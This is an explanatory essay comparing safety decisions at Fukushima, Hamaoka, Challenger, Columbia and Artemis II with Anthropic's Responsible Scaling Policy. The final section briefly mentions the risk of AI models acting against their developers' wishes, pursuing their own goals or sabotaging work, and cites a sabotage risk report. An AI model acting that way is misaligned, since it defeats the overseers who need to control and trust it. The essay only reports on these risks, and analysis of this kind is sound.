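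The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, demanded to know why an official panel reviewing the plant's safety had not considered the Jogan tsunami. NISA asked TEPCO about that tsunami in August. Yoshida told his staff not to give the new wave heights unless officials asked for them, so at the first briefing they presented only the old figure of 5 to 6 metres.

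The officials did ask, and on about 7 September they learned that the wave could be almost 9 metres high. They understood that this would flood the pump motors and stop the cooling, but they saw no urgency and did not tell their superiors. In March 2010 a more senior official, Yoshinori Moriyama, heard from his staff that the Jogan wave would exceed the level of the site and that TEPCO would probably need a seawall, but he did not ask how high the wave would be.

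TEPCO gave NISA the figure of 15.7 metres on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. At the same meeting, its staff said they had just asked the government's earthquake experts, who were revising the 2002 assessment, for wording that left the source of the Jogan earthquake open and did not suggest that such earthquakes recurred. If the experts had agreed, TEPCO would have softened the warning before the public saw it. NISA's officials urged the company to hurry but ordered nothing. Nuclear Engineering International reported that TEPCO later denied press reports that the agency had told it to prepare for larger tsunamis, and the record of these meetings supports the denial.

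Officials also had a reassuring estimate from analysts, who had put the chance of serious damage to a reactor core at about one in a million per reactor per year. But the analysts had considered only failures inside the plant, such as broken equipment and operators' mistakes. They also assumed that the power grid and the backup generators would fail independently. Under that assumption, if each has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of both failing is one in a million. But a great earthquake can cut the grid and send a wave that floods the generators within the hour, so the two chances cannot simply be multiplied.

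The history of the trench suggested a much larger risk. A 6% chance of such an earthquake in 30 years is about one in 500 a year. If only one in ten of these earthquakes flooded the reactors, the yearly risk would be one in 5,000, which is 200 times the official figure.

The Investigation Committee found that lawsuits also contributed to NISA's passivity. Residents had sued to stop nuclear plants, and the government had defended its existing rules as sufficient. Officials worried that requiring protection against severe accidents would amount to admitting that those rules had been inadequate, so they left it to the companies. One TEPCO official told the committee that "there'd be no end to it" if the company began to plan for natural disasters beyond what its plants were designed to withstand.

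### Two views of the same estimate

In 2012 an inquiry by Japan's parliament concluded that the disaster was man-made and that TEPCO and the regulators could have prevented it. The inquiry also described a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO", according to International House of Japan (2026). The courts have disagreed with one another.

| Date | Court | Question | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Were three former executives criminally negligent? | No |
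| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Was the state liable to residents? | No, by three votes to one |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Did former executives owe TEPCO damages? | Yes, ¥13.3 trillion from four of them |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Should the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro stand? | Yes |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Should the award of damages stand? | No |

The judges awarded the ¥13.3 trillion in a suit by TEPCO's shareholders. They found the 2002 assessment scientifically reliable because Japan's leading researchers had compiled it. They called Muto's decision to consult the society instead of acting "unforgivable", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022).

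The High Court overturned the award. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge held that TEPCO should have respected the assessment but was not necessarily obliged to act on it. The judges did not regard the prediction as "pressing data" that called for immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal.

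In the criminal case, the district court had doubted that the assessment was objectively reliable. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals on 5 March 2025, agreeing with the lower courts that the accident was unpredictable (The Japan Times, 2025). It dropped the case against the third executive, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, because he had died.

The courts meant that the evidence was too weak to create a legal duty. They can hardly have meant that nobody had thought of such a wave, because TEPCO's own staff had calculated one of 15.7 metres. The courts' standard is reasonable for a criminal conviction, where the accused should get the benefit of any doubt. A nuclear plant's owner should apply nearly the opposite standard when deciding how to protect its neighbours, so the acquittals do not show that Muto's decision was good.

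### Whether a wall would have worked

Even if Muto had approved the wall in July 2008, a four-year project would have ended in mid-2012, more than a year after the accident. Only a shutdown or some quicker form of protection could have prevented it.

The wall might also have been in the wrong place. TEPCO calculated that the tsunami would rise above the 10-metre ground mainly at the southern end of the site and stay just below it near reactor 2. Engineers who followed that estimate could have built a high wall in the south and left much of the seafront open. The earthquake was far stronger than the one in the model, and the tsunami came over the seafront as well. For this reason the Supreme Court cleared the state in June 2022, in four lawsuits over whether the assessment was reliable and whether the government could have prevented the accident (JAIF). The dissenting judge thought TEPCO would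 also have had to make its buildings watertight, and this would have saved the reactors.

If the wall had cost ¥50 billion and had been certain to prevent the ¥13.3 trillion that the district court awarded for TEPCO's losses, it would have broken even at a disaster probability of about 0.4%. If it had only a one-in-four chance of working, the break-even probability would have been 1.5%. The record of past earthquakes gave about 6% over 30 years, so even the less reliable wall was worth building unless that figure was about four times too high. It may have been, because not every such earthquake would have flooded the reactors and the scientists themselves had graded their confidence C. But the calculation also leaves out everything that residents lost, which would lower the break-even probability.

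TEPCO could have taken much cheaper precautions. The Investigation Committee found that the plant had no stock of spare batteries, air compressors or generator trucks. It did have fire engines, which TEPCO had bought after the 2007 earthquake. On the afternoon of the disaster, Yoshida told his staff to consider using them to pump water into the reactors, but no team thought the job was theirs, and pumping began about 11 hours later. TEPCO could have run drills and stored spare equipment on higher ground without first settling how high a tsunami could be. These measures might not have saved all three reactors, but the 2008 estimate was strong enough to justify them, even if it was too weak to justify an immediate shutdown.

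### The wall at Tokai No. 2

Further down the coast, the Tokai No. 2 nuclear plant had a wall 4.91 metres high around its seawater pumps. In 2007 the local prefecture published a new map of possible tsunami flooding. The plant's owner, Japan Atomic Power, recalculated the highest wave as 5.72 metres and decided to raise the wall to 6.11 metres.

The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres at the Tokai Daini nuclear plant. Workers had not finished sealing the gaps where pipes and cables passed through its new wall, so water got in and stopped one of the three emergency generators. The other two kept the reactor cool. The sea would have come over the old wall and could have stopped all three.

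In TEPCO's defence, it had also checked its plants against the new prefectural estimates and found that the estimates did not exceed its existing design. Japan Atomic Power needed only another 1.2 metres of wall, whereas TEPCO faced a wave almost 6 metres above the ground its reactors stood on. But Japan Atomic Power acted on a disaster-planning map without waiting for the engineering society to revise its method, and even its unfinished defence was enough. The Onagawa plant, north of Fukushima, was helped by luck. It withstood a wave of about 13 metres largely because its owner had chosen ground at 14.8 metres around 1970.

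### A regulator that can refuse

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is independent of the industry ministry. Since 2013 the burden of proof has been on companies, which must show the NRA that a reactor meets stricter earthquake and tsunami standards before they restart it. In November 2024 the NRA rejected a restart for the first time, because the owner of the Tsuruga No. 2 reactor could not rule out an active fault beneath it. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and 15 have resumed operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

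TEPCO restarted its first reactor, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa No. 6, on 21 January 2026, behind a seawall 15 metres above sea level (The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026)). The company had strong reasons to hurry. The rating agency S&P estimated that this reactor alone could save TEPCO about ¥100 billion a year in electricity purchases (Money.bg's *15 години след "Фукушима", най-голямата АЕЦ в света отново работи*). Japan also needed the power during a global oil crisis, according to Yamaguchi's *Reactor reboot at world’s largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026).

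Even so, TEPCO halted the reactor soon after the restart, when an alarm went off as operators withdrew the control rods. A damaged part caused a second alarm in March. Commercial operation began on 16 April, seven weeks late (Kyodo News, *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO’s recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*). In November TEPCO postponed the restart of a second reactor because of a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*). The company now accepts losses to deal with faults it can find and repair, but none of these delays involved an unquantified risk like the tsunami that its staff estimated in 2008.

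### The earthquake data at Hamaoka

The Hamaoka plant, owned by Chubu Electric Power, lies in the zone where scientists expect a great earthquake along the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast. It has been idle since the government asked for its closure in 2011. Chubu applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors, which required it to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might have to withstand.

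Each computer simulation of an earthquake gives a different pattern of shaking. Chubu's staff chose one pattern and then picked 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The company had told the NRA that it generated 20 patterns and chose the one closest to their average. Suppose that peak shaking across a fair set of simulations averaged 1,000 units and ranged from 700 to 1,300. Someone who wanted a figure of 850 could pick a pattern with that peak and add 19 others with peaks between 750 and 950. The regulator would see 20 genuine simulations and an apparently typical choice, and would underestimate the shaking by 15%.

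Outside lawyers appointed by Chubu found misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. World Nuclear News reported that the misconduct had begun by about 2012 and that staff felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. Senior managers dismissed concerns that whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021.

The NRA's experts did not notice. In September 2023 they broadly approved Chubu's estimate of the strongest shaking, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026). Requiring a company to prove safety gives it a reason to investigate, as Arcuri argued, but at Hamaoka it also gave staff a reason to cheat. An independent regulator cannot act on a warning that the company has removed from the data unless the regulator repeats the calculations or somebody tells it what was removed.

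In February 2025 somebody reported Chubu Electric's data fraud at the Hamaoka plant through the NRA's whistleblower system (The Japan News' *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal*, 2026). Chubu admitted the misconduct that December. In January 2026 the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called it "a fabrication" and suspended the review, according to Jiji Press' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*. He did this even though the government's energy plan called for making maximum use of nuclear power. By contrast, NISA had known since 2009 that a wave could disable the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi and had never ordered TEPCO to address the risk.

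Chubu withdrew both applications in September 2026, and its president and chairman resigned. In November it announced penalties for seven former executives. It asked Satoru Katsuno, the president at the time of the misconduct, to give back half of six months' pay, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

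## The Challenger launch decision and NASA's later rules on dissent

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, got a much better hearing than the whistleblowers at Hamaoka, whose warnings managers dismissed. On the evening of 27 January 1986, the engineers spent almost two hours telling NASA why it should not launch the shuttle Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning. Their managers backed them at first but changed their minds before midnight. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

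### How the joints sealed

Each booster had a stack of four steel cases filled with solid fuel. Workers joined the cases at the launch site, so engineers called the joints between them field joints. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint. Hot gas leaking through a joint could burn through the metal and destroy the shuttle.

At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap between the steel parts, with the secondary ring as a backup. But the pressure also bent the joint and widened the gap, so the rubber had to spring out fast enough to keep up with the metal.

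Rubber stiffens in the cold. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed a rubber ring between two metal plates, then moved the plates apart about as fast as a joint opened, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. These results were alarming because a joint reached most of its pressure in about 0.6 seconds. But shuttles had flown at 75°F and returned, since the primary ring usually sealed before the gap opened far. The test therefore couldn't show at what temperature a real joint would fail.

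### Six waivers

Engineers had known about the bending since 1977, and the evidence of trouble grew for eight years.

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Pressure bent the joint open, not closed as Thiokol had expected | Kept the design, which a NASA engineer had called unacceptable |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
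| December 1982 | The secondary ring might not seal once the joint had bent | Listed the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded rings in two joints on one flight | Accepted more erosion, up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Gas had got past the primary ring in two field joints after a launch at 53°F | Called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
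| June 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had reached the secondary | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each flight |

The calculated maximum loss of 0.090 inches looked safe because a ring with a 0.095-inch cut had still sealed in the laboratory, a margin of about 5%. The nozzle ring that Thiokol examined in June 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice that maximum. The calculation had assumed that the ring would seal, but this one had not.

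Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint was supposed to stop launches until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the nozzle rings showed heat damage after five of them. He told the Commission that a constraint required him to check whether new damage was within past experience. That standard made damage easier to accept each time it occurred.

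NASA's rules also required him to tell the managers of the whole shuttle program about the constraint, but they never heard of it. He put no constraint on the field joints, one of which later failed and destroyed Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle, it should have been suspect for the field joints too.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he had done so "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy called that entry a mistake, but because of it Challenger flew five days later with no waiver on record.

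### The teleconference of 27 January

Because of strong crosswinds, NASA had postponed the launch to 9:38 the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F. The coldest earlier launch was in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F by Thiokol's calculation. On a first call, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon.

A second call began at 8:45 p.m. between Thiokol's plant in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that cold rings would seal later, when the secondary ring might no longer work as a backup. His best evidence was the soot that gas had blown past a primary ring in January 1985. The soot was jet black and extended almost a third of the way around the joint.

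Someone objected that a launch at 75°F had also left soot behind an O-ring. Boisjoly answered that there had been much less of it. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Mulloy did not accept his reasoning, because he thought the secondary ring would be in position to seal if gas got past the primary in the first moments. He also objected to creating a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights. He later testified that with such a rule, "we may not be able to launch until next April". George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's interpretation of the data but would not launch against the company's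 advice.

Mulloy had a point, since 53°F was only the coldest seal temperature at any earlier launch, and nobody knew that seals failed below it. But a 53°F limit would not have stopped any of the 24 previous flights, so it probably would not have grounded the shuttle until April.

Doubts about 53°F also did not justify launching at 26°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, argued that the company had qualified the boosters only for 40°F to 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called that asinine, because so much fuel would barely cool even after hours at 100 below zero. The forecast was also below NASA's existing limit for air temperature, which Mulloy told the Rogers Commission was 31°F.

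At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately but took thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend launching, without asking the engineers for a vote.

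Thiokol's managers reasoned that a primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. In tests, rings had sealed with cuts 0.125 inches deep. That depth was 2.4 times the worst erosion seen in a field joint, not three times, and the nozzle ring had lost more. Thiokol had run those tests at ordinary temperatures, so they showed that a damaged ring could seal but did not address Boisjoly's worry that a stiff ring would move too slowly. NASA had two successful tests at 30°F, but they used a scaled-down device, not a real joint.

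Around 11 p.m. Joseph Kilminster, who managed the booster program at Thiokol, read out the new recommendation. Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings.

The launch director, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters and Aldrich all told the Rogers Commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. The launch director said that if he had known, he would not have launched below 53°F. That was easy to say after the accident, but none of the three had the chance to decide with that knowledge before the launch.

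Thiokol's managers overrode their engineers without learning anything new about cold seals during the caucus. They reinterpreted old tests more hopefully. The officials with the final say then received advice that left out the engineers' warning.

### Who had to prove what

A contractor normally had to convince NASA that its hardware was ready to fly. Lund testified that the roles were reversed that evening, and that he realized this only days later. Thiokol had tried to prove that the boosters would fail, but, he said, "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

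No shuttle had flown with O-rings below 53°F. Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, so this lack of experience was a reason to wait. Once Thiokol had to prove the launch was dangerous, the same lack of experience weakened its engineers' case.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have proved the seals would fail in the cold, since five of Challenger's six field joints held.

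Not everyone on the call agreed that the burden of proof had moved. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), who wrote their paper with Boisjoly, report that Russell thought the call was much like an ordinary readiness review. They also quote Hardy, who said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Hardy's remark suggests that NASA's managers sincerely believed the cold added no risk. Robison and his coauthors reply that the managers could hardly have believed this about boosters colder than their certified limit unless they assumed the flight would succeed until someone showed it would fail.

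### What the flight records could have shown

During the call, people compared temperatures only for flights that had damaged O-rings. Seven flights had damage in the field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Those temperatures are spread across the range, so temperature seems to matter little when only these flights are considered. To see its effect, they also needed to compare the flights without damage. Similarly, someone who studied only car crashes might decide that ice is harmless, because most crashes happen on dry roads.

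The Commission's list of launches makes that comparison possible. The counts below leave out one flight, at 80°F, whose boosters were lost at sea.

| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

All 16 undamaged flights took off at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be

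7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.4%.

Another possible cause of the damage was the compressed-air test of the seals before each flight, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. NASA doubled the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch in early 1984, and all four cold flights came after that. But the same calculation gives 1.1% for just the 15 flights since the change, six of which had damage. The higher pressure may well have caused damage too, but it does not account for the effect of the cold.

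The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had carried out an analysis like this. Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, blamed the engineers and claimed that one good chart would have stopped the launch. Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers didn't have the launch temperatures for most flights, although they had asked for them, and that Tufte's chart mixed ring temperatures with air temperatures. Probably no chart would have settled the matter, because Thiokol would still have had to predict what would happen at a temperature far below any it showed.

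In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used data from 23 earlier flights to estimate the risk of launching at different temperatures. They used logistic regression to estimate the chance of O-ring damage at each temperature, and then estimated how likely that damage was to end in catastrophe. At 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints at launch, they put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 13% or more. They estimated that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

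Those figures depend on extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008) argue in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* that logistic regression is not suited to that. Their method combines the flight data with expert judgment and gives several probabilities, depending on how strongly the experts think temperature affects the rings. So even with the full data, there was no agreed way to calculate the number that Boisjoly's listeners wanted.

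NASA could have made the decision without knowing the exact risk. If the 1989 estimates were right, waiting for warmer weather would have lowered the risk by 11 percentage points, so it was worth waiting unless the delay cost more than 11% of the value of a shuttle and seven lives. Even if the true reduction was a hundredth as large, NASA should have accepted a delay that cost up to a thousandth of that value.

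NASA was also in a poor position to demand a probability. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) attributes the accident partly to the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis. NASA's former head of reliability told the magazine, "Statistics don't count for anything." During the Apollo program, managers had stopped calculating the risk of a fatal accident because the estimates were so high. Before Challenger, NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight. Later analysis put it at roughly one in 100.

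### Pressure or habit

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap, which required frequent launches. It flew nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and hoped for 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found that even nine had strained the system, and that commitments to customers might sometimes have obscured engineering concerns. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer". NASA had estimated the booster contract's value at $800 million when Thiokol won it in 1973.

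The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, on which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* is based. She looked for evidence that managers broke rules to meet the schedule, and concluded that they had mostly followed them. In her account, engineers who found unexpected damage would analyse it, decide it was tolerable and use it as the baseline for judging the next case. She called this the normalization of deviance. She also described "structural secrecy", in which information gets lost between the layers of a large organisation without anyone hiding it. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains how she applied this idea to both the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

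The timing supports Vaughan. NASA's managers were already disregarding ring erosion in early 1982, a year with only three flights, long before the schedule became so tight. Engineers also took part. The chart Boisjoly showed on the call included his reasons for having been comfortable flying in normal weather, and McDonald had signed Thiokol's request to close the O-ring problem. Hardy also refused to launch against Thiokol's objection, which doesn't suggest a man determined to launch whatever the risk.

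But people did break rules. NASA required managers to report launch constraints to their superiors, and Mulloy did not. Aldrich told the Commission that discussions of the seals between Marshall and headquarters had also bypassed his office, against the documented procedure. Vaughan's account is weakest for the half-hour caucus. If Thiokol's managers had simply come to see cold seals as normal, they would not have started the evening by recommending against the launch. The main change before they reversed that recommendation was that NASA, their customer, had objected to it.

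Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to him. Lund said they made him wonder what he had missed. That was a fair reason to reconsider, but not to reverse the advice when he found no answer to his engineers' worry. So habit is probably the best explanation for why NASA was still flying with a faulty joint in 1986, and pressure for why it launched that morning.

Commercial pressure could also have worked in favour of safety. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the O-ring problem soon. Thiokol set up a team to fix the joint in August, but by October the team's members were complaining of delays and lack of support.

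### Columbia and the new rules

During the launch of the shuttle Columbia on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Foam had broken off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit to check for damage. Managers turned them down, partly because nobody had shown that the damage was likely to be serious, which was hard to do without the images. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

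The Columbia engineers were worse off than Boisjoly in one respect, because they had to prove danger before they could collect the evidence. The board that investigated the Columbia accident concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger disaster. Vaughan wrote most of the chapter in the board's report that compares the two accidents, so the chapter is not independent support for her theory about Challenger. Still, NASA managers' reaction to the foam closely resembles their earlier reaction to O-ring erosion.

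The board recommended a technical authority that would control safety requirements and all waivers, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA's later rules give engineering, safety and medical specialists a chain of command separate from the program managers'. Mulloy, a project manager, had waived his own launch constraint six times. Under such rules, he would have needed the agreement of someone outside the project each time.

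NASA also created a formal procedure for dissent. An employee who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can ask for the disagreement to be recorded. Both sides set out the facts and their reasons, and more senior managers and technical authorities decide. If the employee still disagrees, the case can go as far as NASA's administrator.

NASA's later dissent procedure would have helped in 1986, when the warning got no further than Marshall. But it helps only if someone uses it, and nobody spoke up when Reinartz asked for objections. It also does not guarantee that senior officials will require the people who want to fly to show that flying is safe.

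### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA faced a similar choice before Artemis II, its first crewed flight around the Moon since Apollo. On the uncrewed Artemis I mission in 2022, the Orion capsule's heat shield had lost chunks of charred material during re-entry. The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024) reported that the investigation helped delay the next flight. NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the material. It decided to fly the crew with the same type of shield, but on a different re-entry path.

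The new path shortened the hottest part of re-entry from about 14 minutes to 8, according to the website New Space Economy. In case the shield failed in places, NASA had also tested the structure beneath it in extreme heat for up to 10 minutes. In National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, Orion's program manager said he still expected the shield to lose some charred material, but less than before.

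Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had spent two decades as a NASA research scientist, objected that NASA had not first tried the new path without a crew, Scientific American reported. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had helped NASA review the problem. According to KQ2, he called the shield "deviant" and said NASA would not have chosen to give it to its astronauts, but he thought the agency understood the problem well enough to fly.

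In *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*, Hill, the chairman of the independent review team, says that two members at first opposed flying the shield as built. He says NASA's tests and the openness of its engineers persuaded them, and that the team's final conclusions were unanimous. NASA heavily redacted the team's report before publishing it, so outsiders could not check what had changed the two members' minds.

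On 8 January 2026 Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, brought critics together with the engineers and the review team. Camarda wrote in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final, and that Camarda was not allowed to present his case. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* reports that the two former astronauts who attended, including Camarda, appeared to accept the decision afterwards. Camarda nevertheless continued to object in public.

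Artemis II took off on 1 April with four astronauts. KEYT reported that, according to NASA officials, the mission's managers had been unanimous. This was not an override by the definition used here, because the people NASA had asked to assess the shield supported flying it. Camarda was well qualified, but he was an outside critic.

NASA handled this disagreement much better than it had handled Thiokol's. Engineers had more than a year to look for a cause, and they changed the flight to reduce the danger. The objections reached the head of the agency before launch, even if he had already made up his mind. NASA also accepted much of the burden of proof by running tests to show that the crew would survive a partial failure.

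NASA did not accept all of it. An uncrewed flight on the new path would have provided the most direct evidence, but it would have used up a rocket and a capsule and probably caused years of delay. One safe return also could not settle the argument. NASA planned to use a more permeable material on later missions so that gas could escape. If it keeps to that plan, astronauts will have flown only once with a flaw that NASA already knew about, whereas shuttle crews flew with the faulty joint 25 times.

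## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from a promise to pause to version 3

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, promised not to train or release stronger models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a careful company that pauses alone may make the world less safe. The promise was a self-imposed constraint, like the launch constraint that a NASA manager set and then waived for six shuttle flights in a row.

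Anthropic worried that models might help people make biological weapons, or might one day act against their developers' wishes. Nobody had quantified either risk. Meanwhile, investors' valuation of the company rose from about $4 billion when it made the promise to pause to $380 billion when it withdrew it and $965 billion three months later, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

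### The 2023 design

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first frontier safety framework, a policy in which a developer publishes which AI capabilities it considers dangerous and which safeguards they require. Anthropic (2026) describes the original design as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards. The policy grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

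Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The burden of proof was therefore on the company, but the company also chose the tests, interpreted the results and could change the rules.

Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. It expected that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards, such as protection against misuse by governments. It hoped that by the time models needed those safeguards, the danger would be obvious and governments would help. So from the beginning there was a chance that Anthropic could keep its promise only by stopping.

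### Lapses, exceptions and a precaution

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted to four lapses in its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some tests that the policy named. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one field, staff had not designed the tests to show the required sixfold safety buffer between current models and dangerous ones.

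The company judged that these lapses had made almost no difference to safety, which is plausible for a delay of three days. But it then relaxed two of the rules it had broken, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the sixfold buffer because nobody could predict capabilities well enough to measure one. It also tightened one rule by requiring staff to make an affirmative case that a model was well short of a threshold.

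The next revision to attract criticism took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Until then, the only insiders the ASL-3 security standard did not require protection against were the most sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision extended this exclusion to every insider who was sophisticated or had been compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that large numbers of users tricking a model into helping them were a bigger danger than theft by a few employees. This argument about risk may well be right, but it did not depend on any new discovery, and Anthropic made the change just before the standard would have applied.

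Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported another retreat. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Opus 4 without publishing those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic had already dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels.

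Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards without proof that the model needed them. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said its modelling suggested that someone might be able to use Opus 4 to make a dangerous virus. Since staff could not rule this out, Anthropic added software that screens questions and answers for weapons-related content. This is the policy's clearest success, because the company treated inconclusive tests as a reason for caution, as its own rules required.

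By early 2026 the threshold for automated AI research had become the difficult one to assess. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models at this level. METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report in March, after Anthropic had replaced the whole policy.

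### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. A three-column table lists the dangerous capabilities, what Anthropic plans to do about each and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that every developer show that even the most powerful states could not steal or misuse its models, and that its own chief executive could not misuse them. Anthropic's own plans are more modest and include ambitious security research, complete logs of important development work and published reports. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

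Version 3 replaced the promise to hold back a model until its safeguards were adequate. Two new publications partly fill the role of that promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic can change, and Anthropic publicly grades itself on them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it considers the risk justified. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objected that people had relied on the old promises. In a second post, Mowshowitz called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

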